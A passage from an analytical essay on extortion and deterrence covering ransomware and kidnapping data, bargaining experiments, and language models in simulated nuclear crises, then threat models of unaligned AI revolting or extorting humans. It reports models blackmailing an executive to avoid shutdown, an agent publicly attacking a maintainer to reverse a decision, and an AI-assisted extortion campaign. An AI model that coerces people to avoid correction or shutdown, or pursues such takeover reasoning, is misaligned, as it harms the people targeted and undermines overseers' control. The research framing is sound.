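Most of the figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Coveware negotiates with attackers for its clients and helps the clients recover. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and so benefits if people believe that victims with good backups needn't pay. Chainalysis traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its tools to police, banks and exchanges.

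Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) reports that 19% of Coveware's cases ended in payment in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest rate on record, but notes that these cases are not a representative sample. Coveware's yearly averages in the table come from an earlier edition of that report. The Chainalysis figures come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

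| Year | Coveware's cases that ended in payment | Chainalysis's estimate of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77% | – |
| 2020 | 70% | – |
| 2021 | 49% | – |
| 2022 | 41% | 79% |
| 2023 | 37% | 72% |
| 2024 | 30% | 63% |
| 2025 | 24% | 29% |

Both series fall, but their levels differ widely until 2025. A survey by the security company Sophos (2026) shows no such fall. It found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid, close to its four-year average. Sophos leaves out victims who lost data without encryption, and Coveware's clients have all hired expert advice. These differences may explain part of the gap.

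Estimates based on public statements give the lowest payment rate. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,748 victims whose decisions became public between 2018 and August 2026. Of these, 244 (14%) had paid, and the rate for 2025 was under 8%. The true rate is probably higher, because victims who pay have reason to keep quiet.

The criminals' income has fallen much less than the payment rate. Chainalysis traced $820 million of payments in 2025, 8% less than in 2024. It expects the total to approach or exceed $900 million as it identifies more payments, which could erase the decline. Even that total may be too low, because such firms report only what they can prove with near certainty, according to *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026). Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from about $13,000 to $60,000.

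### What makes a victim pay

As with military threats, the case for giving in depends on how much harm it would prevent. A hospital that would lose $3 million by refusing, and $1 million on top of the ransom by paying, should pay up to $2 million. A bank that would lose $10 million whether or not it paid should pay nothing.

Coveware's cases fit this reasoning. The size of a ransom depends more on the damage to the victim's systems than on the size of the company. According to Veeam, two thirds of all decisions to pay resulted from backups that were missing or didn't work. Victims who had lost data but could still use their systems paid only 15% of the time in the second quarter of 2026.

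Some stolen data is still worth a lot to its owner. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that a group called Silent Ransom stole confidential records from prominent law firms and received some very large payments. These payments helped raise the average to $1.9 million that quarter, even though the median halved to $150,000.

Smaller demands also seem to succeed more often. In the public cases that DCOD describes, the median demand was $700,000 where the victim refused and $250,000 where it paid, though some of the lower figures may reflect haggling. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes the group Akira as asking mid-sized companies for less, and Akira gets paid more often than average. This matches Sechser's argument that powerful states may fail more often because they demand more.

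Trent (2026), in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*, argues that insurance also helps keep extortion profitable. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare insured and uninsured victims with similar damage, which is difficult because attacks differ. In 2023, for example, one casino company reportedly paid $15 million, and another refused to pay and lost about $100 million. The attackers had stolen different data and locked different systems, so the two cases don't show that paying is cheaper, although some executives concluded that it is.

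### Change Healthcare and the promise to delete

In February 2024, a group called ALPHV attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that processes a large share of American medical claims. Many hospitals and pharmacies could not get paid for weeks. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin, about 0.7% of the roughly $3.1 billion it later said the attack cost in total in 2024.

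UnitedHealth said it paid to protect patients' data. But the hacker who carried out the attack for ALPHV complained that the group had kept his share of the money, and said he still had the data. Another group, RansomHub, then demanded a second ransom and published samples of the data. UnitedHealth eventually estimated that the breach affected about 190 million people, and took months to restore all its services.

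The payment could still have been a reasonable gamble, even if the victim hardly believed the attackers' promise. At $22 million, it was worth making if it had more than about a 2% chance of preventing another $1 billion of losses.

Advisers used to say that LockBit, once a leading ransomware group, would keep its word because it needed future victims to trust it. When police seized its systems in 2024, they found that it had not deliberately deleted any stolen data since 2022. Victims couldn't check, so LockBit could cheat them without losing their trust. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that Silent Ransom's internal chats, leaked that year, identified several victims that had paid to keep their breaches secret. A Coveware specialist interviewed in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026) described one victim who had to pay eight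 times.

Few victims now pay when criminals steal files without encrypting them, probably in part because nobody can prove that the criminals have deleted every copy. By contrast, a victim who pays for a decryption key can test it as soon as it arrives.

### Has refusal reduced attacks?

Ransomware attacks appear to have increased as more victims refused to pay. Ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that the groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total so far.

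The lists of victims that ransomware groups publish are a poor measure of attacks, because they mostly name victims who haven't paid. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 companies a year and list every one that refuses to pay. If the share that pays falls from 63% to 29%, the list grows from 370 names to 710 with no increase in attacks. Some groups also add old cases. The rise in listed victims therefore doesn't show that refusing to pay has failed to deter attacks.

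The campaigns of one group, CL0P, are a better test. In each, CL0P exploited a flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once. The estimates come from Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), and the last column is their product.

| Software and year | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number that paid |
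|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None that Coveware recorded | – |

The MOVEit campaign may have produced more payments than the Accellion campaign, even though its victims were only a tenth as likely to pay. After the Cleo campaign, CL0P launched another in 2025, with very poor results. CL0P may have received payments that Coveware didn't see, or hoped that more sensitive data would persuade victims to pay. The Accellion flaw reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which one or two payments could cover.

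When criminals can threaten thousands of victims at little expense, the attacks stay profitable unless nearly all the victims refuse to pay. Each victim that refuses suffers all the resulting harm, while others get most of the benefit. Christiano's majority would avoid this problem if it acted as one, because a single decision would determine whether the extortionist got anything.

Refusing to pay may also push criminals towards more harmful threats. In February 2026, Coveware expected ransomware groups to return to encrypting data because stealing it had become less profitable. By the autumn, Coveware's cases were still moving towards data theft without encryption, although Sophos found that the share of attacks that succeeded in encrypting data had risen from 50% to 56%.

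Criminals do carry out their threats. When Berlin's government refused to pay 30 bitcoins, the ransomware group Rhysida published about 5.8 terabytes of the government's data. Publishing takes almost no effort and warns the next victim, so the threat is easy to believe.

Some governments have banned ransom payments, which commits victims in advance to refusing. According to DCOD, bans on payments by public bodies in North Carolina and Britain have led more organisations to refuse openly. That is evidence about what victims say, but not about whether criminals attack them less.

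Bans on ransom payments may not deter attacks on public bodies. Chainalysis describes ransomware groups as opportunists that look for exposed systems and don't consistently prefer any sector, so many may attack a public body without considering whether it is allowed to pay. Bans could also be very expensive for victims. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local governments with encrypted data paid, more than in any other sector, which suggests that many saw no acceptable alternative.

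### Paying kidnappers

Kidnapping gives a longer record of refusal than ransomware, because some governments have refused to make concessions for decades while others have often paid. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three sets of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. Their statistical model treats kidnappings as random events whose average rate can change abruptly at unknown dates. They estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013.

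Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, doubts that the American policy of refusing concessions deters kidnappers. At a conference in 2014, he called the evidence that it does "meager and unconvincing", according to The Times of Israel. In a review for RAND, he points out that terrorists who kidnapped Americans most often made their demands on other governments. A group that wants its own government to release prisoners has little reason to care whether the United States pays ransoms.

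Jenkins thinks that destroying kidnapping groups works better than refusing their demands. According to HSToday, kidnappings in Latin America declined as governments destroyed the groups responsible, often with great brutality, and attackers seized fewer embassies once the buildings were heavily fortified. Both declines made refusal look more effective than it was.

The two sides use different evidence and partly answer different questions. Brandt and colleagues estimated how kidnappings changed after successful negotiations across many countries. Jenkins examined what kidnappers of Americans wanted and why particular campaigns ended. Americans were the most frequent victims after 2001, with 84 kidnapped, despite their government's policy against paying. Sandler argues that many more would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid. Both sides could be right, since kidnappers who want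 publicity may seize Americans anyway, while those who want money choose victims whose governments pay.

Neither kind of evidence establishes cause and effect. A strong terrorist group may both win more concessions and kidnap more people, in which case some of the increase that Brandt and colleagues found would have happened without the concessions. Jenkins's cases can't show how many kidnappings never took place.

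Even if concessions encourage kidnapping, more hostages may die if governments refuse to pay. On the highest estimate, a government that would face 100 kidnappings if it refused would face 187 if it paid. If half the hostages die when it refuses and a tenth die when it pays, refusal leads to 50 deaths and payment to about 19. These figures leave out anyone the terrorists kill using the ransom money, and preventing those deaths is one of the main reasons for refusing. Jenkins himself thinks there are sound reasons to refuse, whether or not refusal deters kidnapping.

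### Extortion with AI

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped break into networks, analysed the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts. DCOD has since described what it calls the first autonomous AI ransomware, which can attack servers without human help.

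AI could make refusing to pay a weaker deterrent just by making attacks cheaper. If an attack costs $10,000 and the ransom is $400,000, the criminal profits when more than 2.5% of victims pay. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the threshold falls to 0.25%.

An unaligned AI could extort companies separately instead of threatening everyone at once. A doomsday threat might unite humanity against it, whereas each company facing a smaller threat would decide for itself whether to pay. If the AI attacked a million companies and 1% of them paid $60,000 each, it would collect $600 million.

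## Experiments on threats with people and with language models

Experiments can show what people under threat would have agreed to without it, because researchers decide who gets a destructive weapon and can compare the results with bargaining in which nobody has one. Records of ransoms and nuclear crises don't allow that comparison. The drawback of experiments is that using the weapon has no terrible consequences.

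### People with a weapon that hurts both sides

In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) paid people to bargain in pairs over 100 tokens. Each pair had 60 seconds to agree on a split. They could send each other proposals but no messages, and they could not split the tokens exactly in half. If they failed to agree, each received a fixed payment of 30 to 60 tokens, which both knew in advance. Everyone played 11 rounds, and partners and fixed payments changed between rounds.

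In the baseline treatment, neither player had a weapon. In the "Nuke" treatment, if the negotiation failed, one player, the holder, could cut the partner's payment to zero and the holder's own to 9 tokens. The "Threat" treatment was the same, except that the holder had to arm the weapon before firing it. If the holder armed it during the talks, a flashing red frame warned the partner. After arming the weapon, the holder did not have to fire it.

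The researchers recruited 742 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small jobs. Holders always lost at least 21 tokens by firing. Partners did not find out until the whole experiment was over, so firing could not change how they behaved in later rounds. Holders still fired after about one in ten failed negotiations. Because most negotiations succeeded, they fired in fewer than 3% of all encounters, and 85% of holders never fired.

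The table gives average payoffs in tokens, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models. The partner's payoff is the joint payoff minus the holder's.

| Treatment | Partner | Holder | Both together | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (no weapon) | 51.2 | 50.7 | 101.9 | 62% |
| Nuke | 48.5 | 50.3 | 98.8 | 68% |
| Threat | 47.1 | 50.9 | 97.9 | 73% |

Overall, the weapon did not help its holders. Their payoffs hardly changed, while their partners lost about three or four tokens.

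Some of the loss came from firing the weapon and some from bad deals. In some rounds the fixed payments added up to more than 100 tokens, so the pair did better by not agreeing. If each would get 60 without a deal, making one would leave them with 20 fewer tokens in total. In such rounds, about 25% of pairs made a deal in the baseline, compared with 35% in the Nuke treatment and 49% in the Threat treatment. When a deal would have benefited the pair, about 89% reached one in the baseline, and the weapon did not increase that rate.

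### How the results compare with bargaining theory

If both players cared only about their own tokens and knew this about each other, nobody would fire the weapon, so it would make no difference. If holders could commit to firing it, failure to agree would leave the holder with 9 tokens and the partner with none, and Nash's rule would give the holder 54.5.

People behaved somewhere between these two predictions, at least when the partner had more to lose. The table shows two such rounds from the Threat treatment.

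| Fixed payments (partner, holder) | Holder's gain if Nash's rule applied and the threat were binding | Holder's actual gain over the baseline | Partner's actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30 | 19.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| 60, 40 | 14.5 | 2.9 | 7.4 |

These rounds are the most relevant to Christiano's example, in which the minority has far less to lose than the majority. The overall average also includes rounds in which the holder had at least as much to lose as the partner, so it does not show that a doomsday threat would gain an unaligned AI nothing. Still, holders got only a third or a fifth of what Nash's rule would give them for a binding threat, and their partners lost more than the holders gained.

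One reason may be that people don't fully use a strong bargaining position. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call this a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. It happened here even without a weapon. When one player's fixed payment was 60 and the other's was 30, the average deal was about 60 to 40, while Nash's rule predicts 65 to 35. An AI with no preference for equal shares might demand more than these holders did.

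Heinicke and colleagues explain the firing with a model in which people care about their share of the total as well as their own tokens. A player's satisfaction is

(share of the total)^θ × (own tokens)^(1 − θ),

where θ measures spite and runs from 0 to 1. Firing leaves the holder with only 9 tokens, but those 9 are the whole total. If the partner would otherwise get 60 and the holder 30, firing is more satisfying once θ is above about 0.52. If the payments are reversed, θ has to be above about 0.82. The model also allows for impulsive mistakes, which are more likely when they cost less. As it predicts, holders fired more often when the partner's fixed payment was high and their own was low.

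The partners' concessions were often reasonable. In the round with payments of 60 and 30, deals in the Threat treatment left the partner with about 51 tokens. A partner who refused such a deal would get 60 if the holder did not fire and nothing otherwise, so refusing was worse if the chance of firing was above roughly 14%. Participants who thought there was any chance of firing in this case put it at 37% on average.

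Participants generally expected more firing than took place. They predicted a rate of about 24% in the Threat treatment, where holders had to arm the weapon first, and 17% in the Nuke treatment, but the actual rates did not differ noticeably.

Holders armed the weapon in 17% of negotiations, mostly when the talks were going badly. They typically did so with about 20 seconds left, usually after a low offer. The partner's offers then rose by about eight tokens. Offers tend to rise during any negotiation, so not all of that increase can be attributed to the warning. But before the warning, these partners were offering much less than others did at the same stage, and afterwards they offered about as much. The threat seems to have worked mainly on unusually tough bargainers.

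Participants had little money at stake. They earned about $7 on average, and the researchers paid them for only one randomly chosen round. Giving up 21 tokens therefore cost less than $3, and there was only a one in 11 chance that the round would count. When holders explained why they had fired, 29% cited retaliation and 26% cited curiosity, which would presumably be a much rarer motive for starting a nuclear war.

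Larger stakes should make people less willing to fire but would make each firing more harmful, so Heinicke and colleagues don't claim to know which effect would be greater. They also point out that skilled negotiators might use such a weapon better than their participants did.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can give a language model in charge of an imaginary country far more destructive weapons than they could give people in an experiment, because nobody gets hurt. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight countries over 14 days. The same model controlled all eight, choosing each day from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear strikes.

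The researchers had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run imaginary countries in a simulation, with prompts that did not say the countries were imaginary. All five models escalated conflicts to some extent, and most did so even when the simulation began peacefully. The countries tended to start arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The output of some models justified violent actions as deterrence or as a way to strike first. The researchers warned that their results depended on the particular instructions they had used. The models are also now very old.

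In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in a longer and more detailed game between the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie. The game sometimes replaced a move with a more dangerous one, as if by accident, and only the side that had made the move knew this.

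In the table, the last column leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 4 of 12 |

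In every game, at least one side made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. That figure may be too high because it counts every option above a certain level, and some of those options are warnings rather than attacks.

Models reached all-out war three times, but only Gemini chose it. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning or a large nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned the move into all-out war. GPT-5.2 tried to stop short of all-out war, but its earlier moves had brought it close enough for an accident to cause one. Schelling described this danger when he wrote about threats that leave something to chance.

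Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced on nearly three quarters of turns, while Gemini did so only half the time. Claude's mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions of medium severity went further than it had announced. Its opponents could have noticed this pattern but did not adapt to it.

Gemini often wrote that a reputation for being unpredictable was useful, which is the idea behind Nixon's madman theory. It won the fewest games, and its opponents were the most likely to rate it as not credible. There were only 12 games, so its poor record could be due to chance or to other weaknesses in its play.

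GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a deadline and lost all four of them to other models, even though it had more nuclear power than its opponents. It won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign near the end, although Gemini had predicted that it would use only conventional forces. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot be sure that time pressure alone explains the change. Still, restraint in one kind of test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

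### How models respond to threats

Models in these games usually did not back down when an opponent threatened them. In the 268 cases where Payne could observe the response to a nuclear-level action, the opposing model reduced its level of force 25% of the time. After actions at or above the level of tactical nuclear use, it did so 18% of the time. Opposing models more often escalated in return. The few threats that worked mostly came from models that had already shown they would carry out their threats.

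Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a minor concession to surrender, and no model ever chose any of them, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

An AI that never gives in may not be what the majority needs. Theories of refusal predict that extortionists will leave such a target alone if they know its policy, but these models went on threatening each other. When Claude played against itself, each side usually had good reason to believe the other's threats, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a different scenario, neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns. Games in which both sides refused to concede could therefore end in peace or disaster, depending on how aggressively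 the two sides pursued their own aims.

To measure the effect of the threats, we would also need to know how often opponents backed down when nobody threatened them. If they did so only 10% of the time, for example, a rate of 25% would suggest that threats helped. The 268 cases also came from only 21 games, and actions in the same game affect one another, so these cases provide much less evidence than 268 separate crises would.

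The game may have discouraged concessions, because every game ended with a winner and conceding territory brought a player closer to losing. In the token experiment, by contrast, bargainers could give up a few tokens and still go home with half the money. The instructions also encouraged boldness, since they described one leader as unpredictable and included a warning in some scenarios that an opportunity might not come again. Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage. The models may have been playing the characters they were given.

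Human players might also have been aggressive in such a game. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. That study used older models and a different game, so we can't infer from it how experts would have played Payne's.

Oesterheld and colleagues also presented models with threats, but they were testing surrogate goals, so we can learn little from their results about which threats make a model give in.

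### Models that resort to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether models would make threats to protect themselves. The researchers put each model in charge of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude wrote to him that his wife and the board would receive the details of the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to VentureBeat, the message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

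Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Fortune (2025) reports 96% for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody had told the models to do anything malicious, and some acknowledged that blackmail was wrong before going ahead. In a more extreme scenario, models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

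The researchers designed the situation to make blackmail tempting. Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that models turned to harmful behaviour when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The Decoder notes that the 96% rate came from a text-only version of the test. A real model would rarely find a secret about the person planning to replace it and have no other way to object, so these rates don't measure how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's statement at the time that it knew of no real case.

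The scenario fits the argument that an AI might do better with threats to prevent its shutdown than with extortion. A model that expects to be wiped at 5 p.m. has very little to lose by making a threat, and the executive would give up little by postponing the shutdown.

Carrying out the threat would be harder than making it. The model could not send the emails after the executive had deleted it, and if it sent them earlier, it would have nothing left to threaten him with. It would have to schedule them in advance and convince him that he could not stop them. The rates measure how often models wrote a threat, not how often a real executive would have believed it or given in.

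The models in the 2025 tests have since been replaced, and their rates should not be applied to current models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations with at least 14 models from six developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers were searching for serious misbehaviour. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but the number of failures it finds depends partly on how hard the researchers look.

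By then there was also a real case of attempted coercion. Anthropic describes an AI agent that had offered a change to matplotlib, widely used software for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. AISI's agents later put similar pressure on another maintainer during a test on the live internet. In both cases the agents wanted something minor, and a person had the authority to refuse.

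### Agents that do not mind disaster

None of these experiments included an agent that was indifferent to disaster. The holders in the token experiment always lost money by firing. The language models had nothing real to lose, but they were acting as leaders who wanted their countries to win. We cannot infer from a model's choice of nuclear war in a game how it would value a ruined world if it had the power to cause one.

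Researchers could come closer by changing the payments in Heinicke and colleagues' experiment. After a failed negotiation, the partner would get 60 tokens and the holder would get 30 whether or not they fired, so the holder would lose nothing by firing. A holder who could also make a binding commitment to fire would get 65 tokens under Nash's rule, compared with 54.5 when firing leaves them with only 9.

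Human holders might still hesitate to hurt a stranger, even at no cost to themselves. Researchers could therefore use language models as the holders and people as the partners, and tell the partners truthfully how the models had behaved in earlier rounds. This would test whether people give more to an opponent when they have good reason to think it will fire. But with only a few dollars at stake, many people might refuse out of curiosity.

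## Can aligned AI deter unaligned AI by putting its assets at risk?

In the cases that worry Christiano, an unaligned AI threatens something that humans value. Humans could also threaten the unaligned AI, and use aligned AI to carry out the threat. They would not have to block every attack if they could make the unaligned AI lose more by attacking than it expected to gain.

Deterrence of this kind depends on five conditions. The AI must value something that it can't hide and that humans can destroy. After an attack, humans must know who was responsible. The AI must believe that humans would retaliate if it attacked and hold back if it didn't. Nuclear states meet these conditions fairly well with one another, because cities don't move, satellites can show where a missile came from, and governments want to survive. An AI that can copy itself, and whose goals nobody knows, is much harder to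 deter this way.

### Testing the conditions on an AI

Deleting one copy of an AI may do little to set back its goals if other copies pursue them too. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers how much copies care about one another, which affects how many of them humans would have to pay for good behaviour. Copies could range from valuing $5 for another copy as much as $5 for themselves to not caring what other copies get. How much they care also matters for threats, because humans could deter selfish copies one at a time.

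An AI that wants paperclips may value its copies only because they help it make paperclips, in which case it would mind losing its factories just as much. But humans must know what an AI wants to threaten it this way, and an AI that expects threats has a reason to hide its goals. Chips and electricity are more promising targets because almost any goal requires them. Large data centres are also hard to hide, though humans depend on them too.

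Aligned AI would be most useful for carrying out the threat. If an unaligned AI released a plague that killed everyone, aligned AI would still control 99% of the world's computers and could keep fighting. The unaligned AI would have to defeat it before taking over. This could be a strong deterrent, but only if humans had built their AI to fight on after their deaths and the unaligned AI knew it. Both sides would also have to keep their power stations running without people, which neither can do yet.

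Identifying the attacker could be difficult. OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. An unaligned AI could work through stolen accounts or make its attack look like a foreign government's. A false accusation might be worse than none, because it would punish an AI that had behaved well and show other AIs that good behaviour does not protect them.

Even if humans knew who was responsible, they might not want to retaliate. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models a misaligned AI that needs zinc and can either buy it from humans or steal it. Humans can punish theft, for instance by limiting the AI's electricity and computing power. The AI buys the zinc if it expects punishment, but humans will punish it only if doing so leaves them better off than tolerating the theft.

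Suppose that humans would lose 20 units of value by shutting down the AI, because hospitals use the same data centres. They would shut it down if it stole 30 units but not if it stole 5, so the AI could safely steal 5 at a time. Humans might punish small thefts anyway to protect their reputation, but they would lose four times as much from each punishment as from the theft.

### When a revolt is worthwhile

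Suppose an AI has 10 units of resources if it keeps the peace, 100 if it revolts successfully and 0 if its revolt fails. If it values each unit equally, a revolt is worth 100 times the chance of success, so the AI revolts if that chance is above 10%. If its utility is the square root of its resources, peace is worth about 3.2 and a successful revolt is worth 10, so it revolts only if its chance of success is above about 32%.

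Humans can also raise the threshold by punishing failure. If K is the AI's payoff from keeping the peace, S its payoff from a successful revolt and F its payoff from a failed one, it revolts when the chance of success exceeds

(K − F) / (S − F).

This threshold is one minus Ellsberg's critical risk. If the first AI loses another 20 when a revolt fails, F is −20 and the threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

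| The AI's situation | Peace | Failed revolt | It revolts if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values each unit equally | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Its utility is the square root of what it has | 10 | 0 | 32% |
| Linear utility, and humans punish failed revolts | 10 | −20 | 25% |
| The same, but humans trace only half of failed revolts | 10 | −10 on average | 18% |
| Humans punish every failed revolt, but also punish the AI half the time when it keeps the peace | −5 on average | −20 | 12.5% |
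| Linear utility, no punishment, but humans pay it more for peace | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| It expects humans to delete it whatever it does | 0 | 0 | 0%: any chance is enough |

A threat of punishment can make up for weak defences. Suppose better security cuts the linear AI's chance of success from 30% to 20%. It would still revolt, because its threshold without punishment is 10%, but a penalty of 20 for failure would deter it.

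The row with a threshold of 12.5% shows how much weaker the threat becomes when the AI doubts that humans will hold back.

Paying the AI another 15 for keeping the peace has the same effect as a penalty of 20 for a failed revolt. Humans would have to pay the AI every time it kept the peace, whereas they would punish it only after a failed revolt. But payment, unlike a threat, gives the AI a reason to reveal what it wants.

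An AI that expects to be deleted has nothing to lose by attacking. Making it averse to risk, by having it value each outcome at its square root, would not help, because an outcome worth zero would still be worth zero. Humans could deter it by punishment only if they threatened something worse than deletion. With a further penalty of 20, it would attack only if its chance of success were above about 17%, rather than at any chance above zero.

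### Threatening something only the AI values

Deterrence can also reduce what an AI gains by extortion. Under Nash's rule, humans would not improve on the even split by having their own doomsday device. So they need to threaten something that matters only to the AI and would survive the AI's own attack.

Suppose the AI has sent a factory into space that is worth 0.4 to it, in addition to any share of the world. If talks fail, the AI destroys the world and a device that humans have built destroys the factory. The disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −0.4), with the humans' payoff first. The AI's share is then

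(1 − 0.4 − 0) / 2 = 0.3,

so the split moves from 50–50 to 70–30 in the humans' favour. If humans rated extinction at −0.5, the same threat would cut the AI's share from 75% to 55%.

To get back to 99%, humans would have to threaten something worth 0.98 to the AI, nearly as much as the whole world. The AI would also have strong reasons to move the factory, build a copy or prepare a worse threat of its own. If it thought humans had only a 50% chance of destroying the factory, the threat would count for 0.2 and the AI would get 40%.

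The device would also have to work after everyone was dead, so humans would need to make it automatic or let their AI control it. A false alarm could then start a war. If an automatic system had a 1% chance each year of retaliating by mistake, it would have about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 30 years.

### Rights and trade

Legal penalties have little effect on an AI that expects to be deleted, so Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems something to lose. They argue that humans and AI are pushed towards conflict by current law, under which AI systems are the property of the companies that make them. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer one that shares 80%, so it has a strong reason to reprogram the AI or shut it down. The AI has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans a stronger reason to act against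 it.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side tries to disable the other permanently although both would be better off at peace.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AI a legal right not to be shut down would secure peace between humans and AI. Humans could not convincingly promise to respect the right as AI became more capable. The right would also benefit AI only at humans' expense, and in many cases no set of such rights would make peace the better choice for both.

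They would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations can. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as computing power in return for a cancer treatment. Both sides would gain from each bargain, and going to war would mean losing the gains from many more. Once an AI owned property, courts could also fine it.

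A made-up example shows how trade might change the choice between peace and attack. Suppose each side gets 50 if both keep the peace and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 80 and the other gets nothing. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If future trade adds 100 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, a side with a peaceful opponent gets 150 by keeping the peace and 80 by attacking.

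In this example, however, attacking is still the best reply to an attack, so two sides convinced that war was coming would still fight, and mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Each side does better by keeping the peace unless it thinks the other is more than about 78% likely to attack. Peace can therefore survive much more distrust with trade than without it.

The proposal depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might, even if AI became better at every job, because an AI's time could be so valuable that it would pay people to do less valuable work. This is a good argument that some trade would continue, but it doesn't show that the trade would be worth more to the AI than the land and energy that people use. If the trade were worth 5 a year to the AI and those resources were worth 8, the AI would gain by getting rid of people whenever it could do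 so with little loss to itself.

Salib and Goldstein also consider the danger that AI systems would use their new rights to gain power. They think this is less likely than it seems, and that wherever the rights affect an AI's behaviour, they should on balance make it safer.

### Does a misaligned superintelligence have to be predatory?

Thompson reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion without assuming that humans can enforce anything. He starts with a case in which humans can punish a misaligned superintelligence, then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

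If no government can punish the AI, humans may be able to move to the territory of a rival AI that takes less from them. An AI that wants to keep its humans then has to limit what it takes. If there is no rival, a patient AI still has a reason to leave people enough to keep working. Suppose it could either take 40 every year, or take 100 this year and only 10 a year afterwards because people would produce so little. Taking 40 every year is better for the AI if it values income next year at more than two thirds of the same income this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan.

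Thompson's hardest case is a powerful AI that has only one chance to take anything. Humans could protect themselves by producing just enough to live on. The AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so a patient enough AI would pay humans in advance to produce more. Thompson concludes that an AI would take everything only if punishment, escape and patience all failed.

The argument works only while an AI gains more from living people than from what they would leave behind. In the example above, suppose robots could use the land and factories to produce 60 a year after the people were gone. The AI would then do better to take everything, however patient it was.

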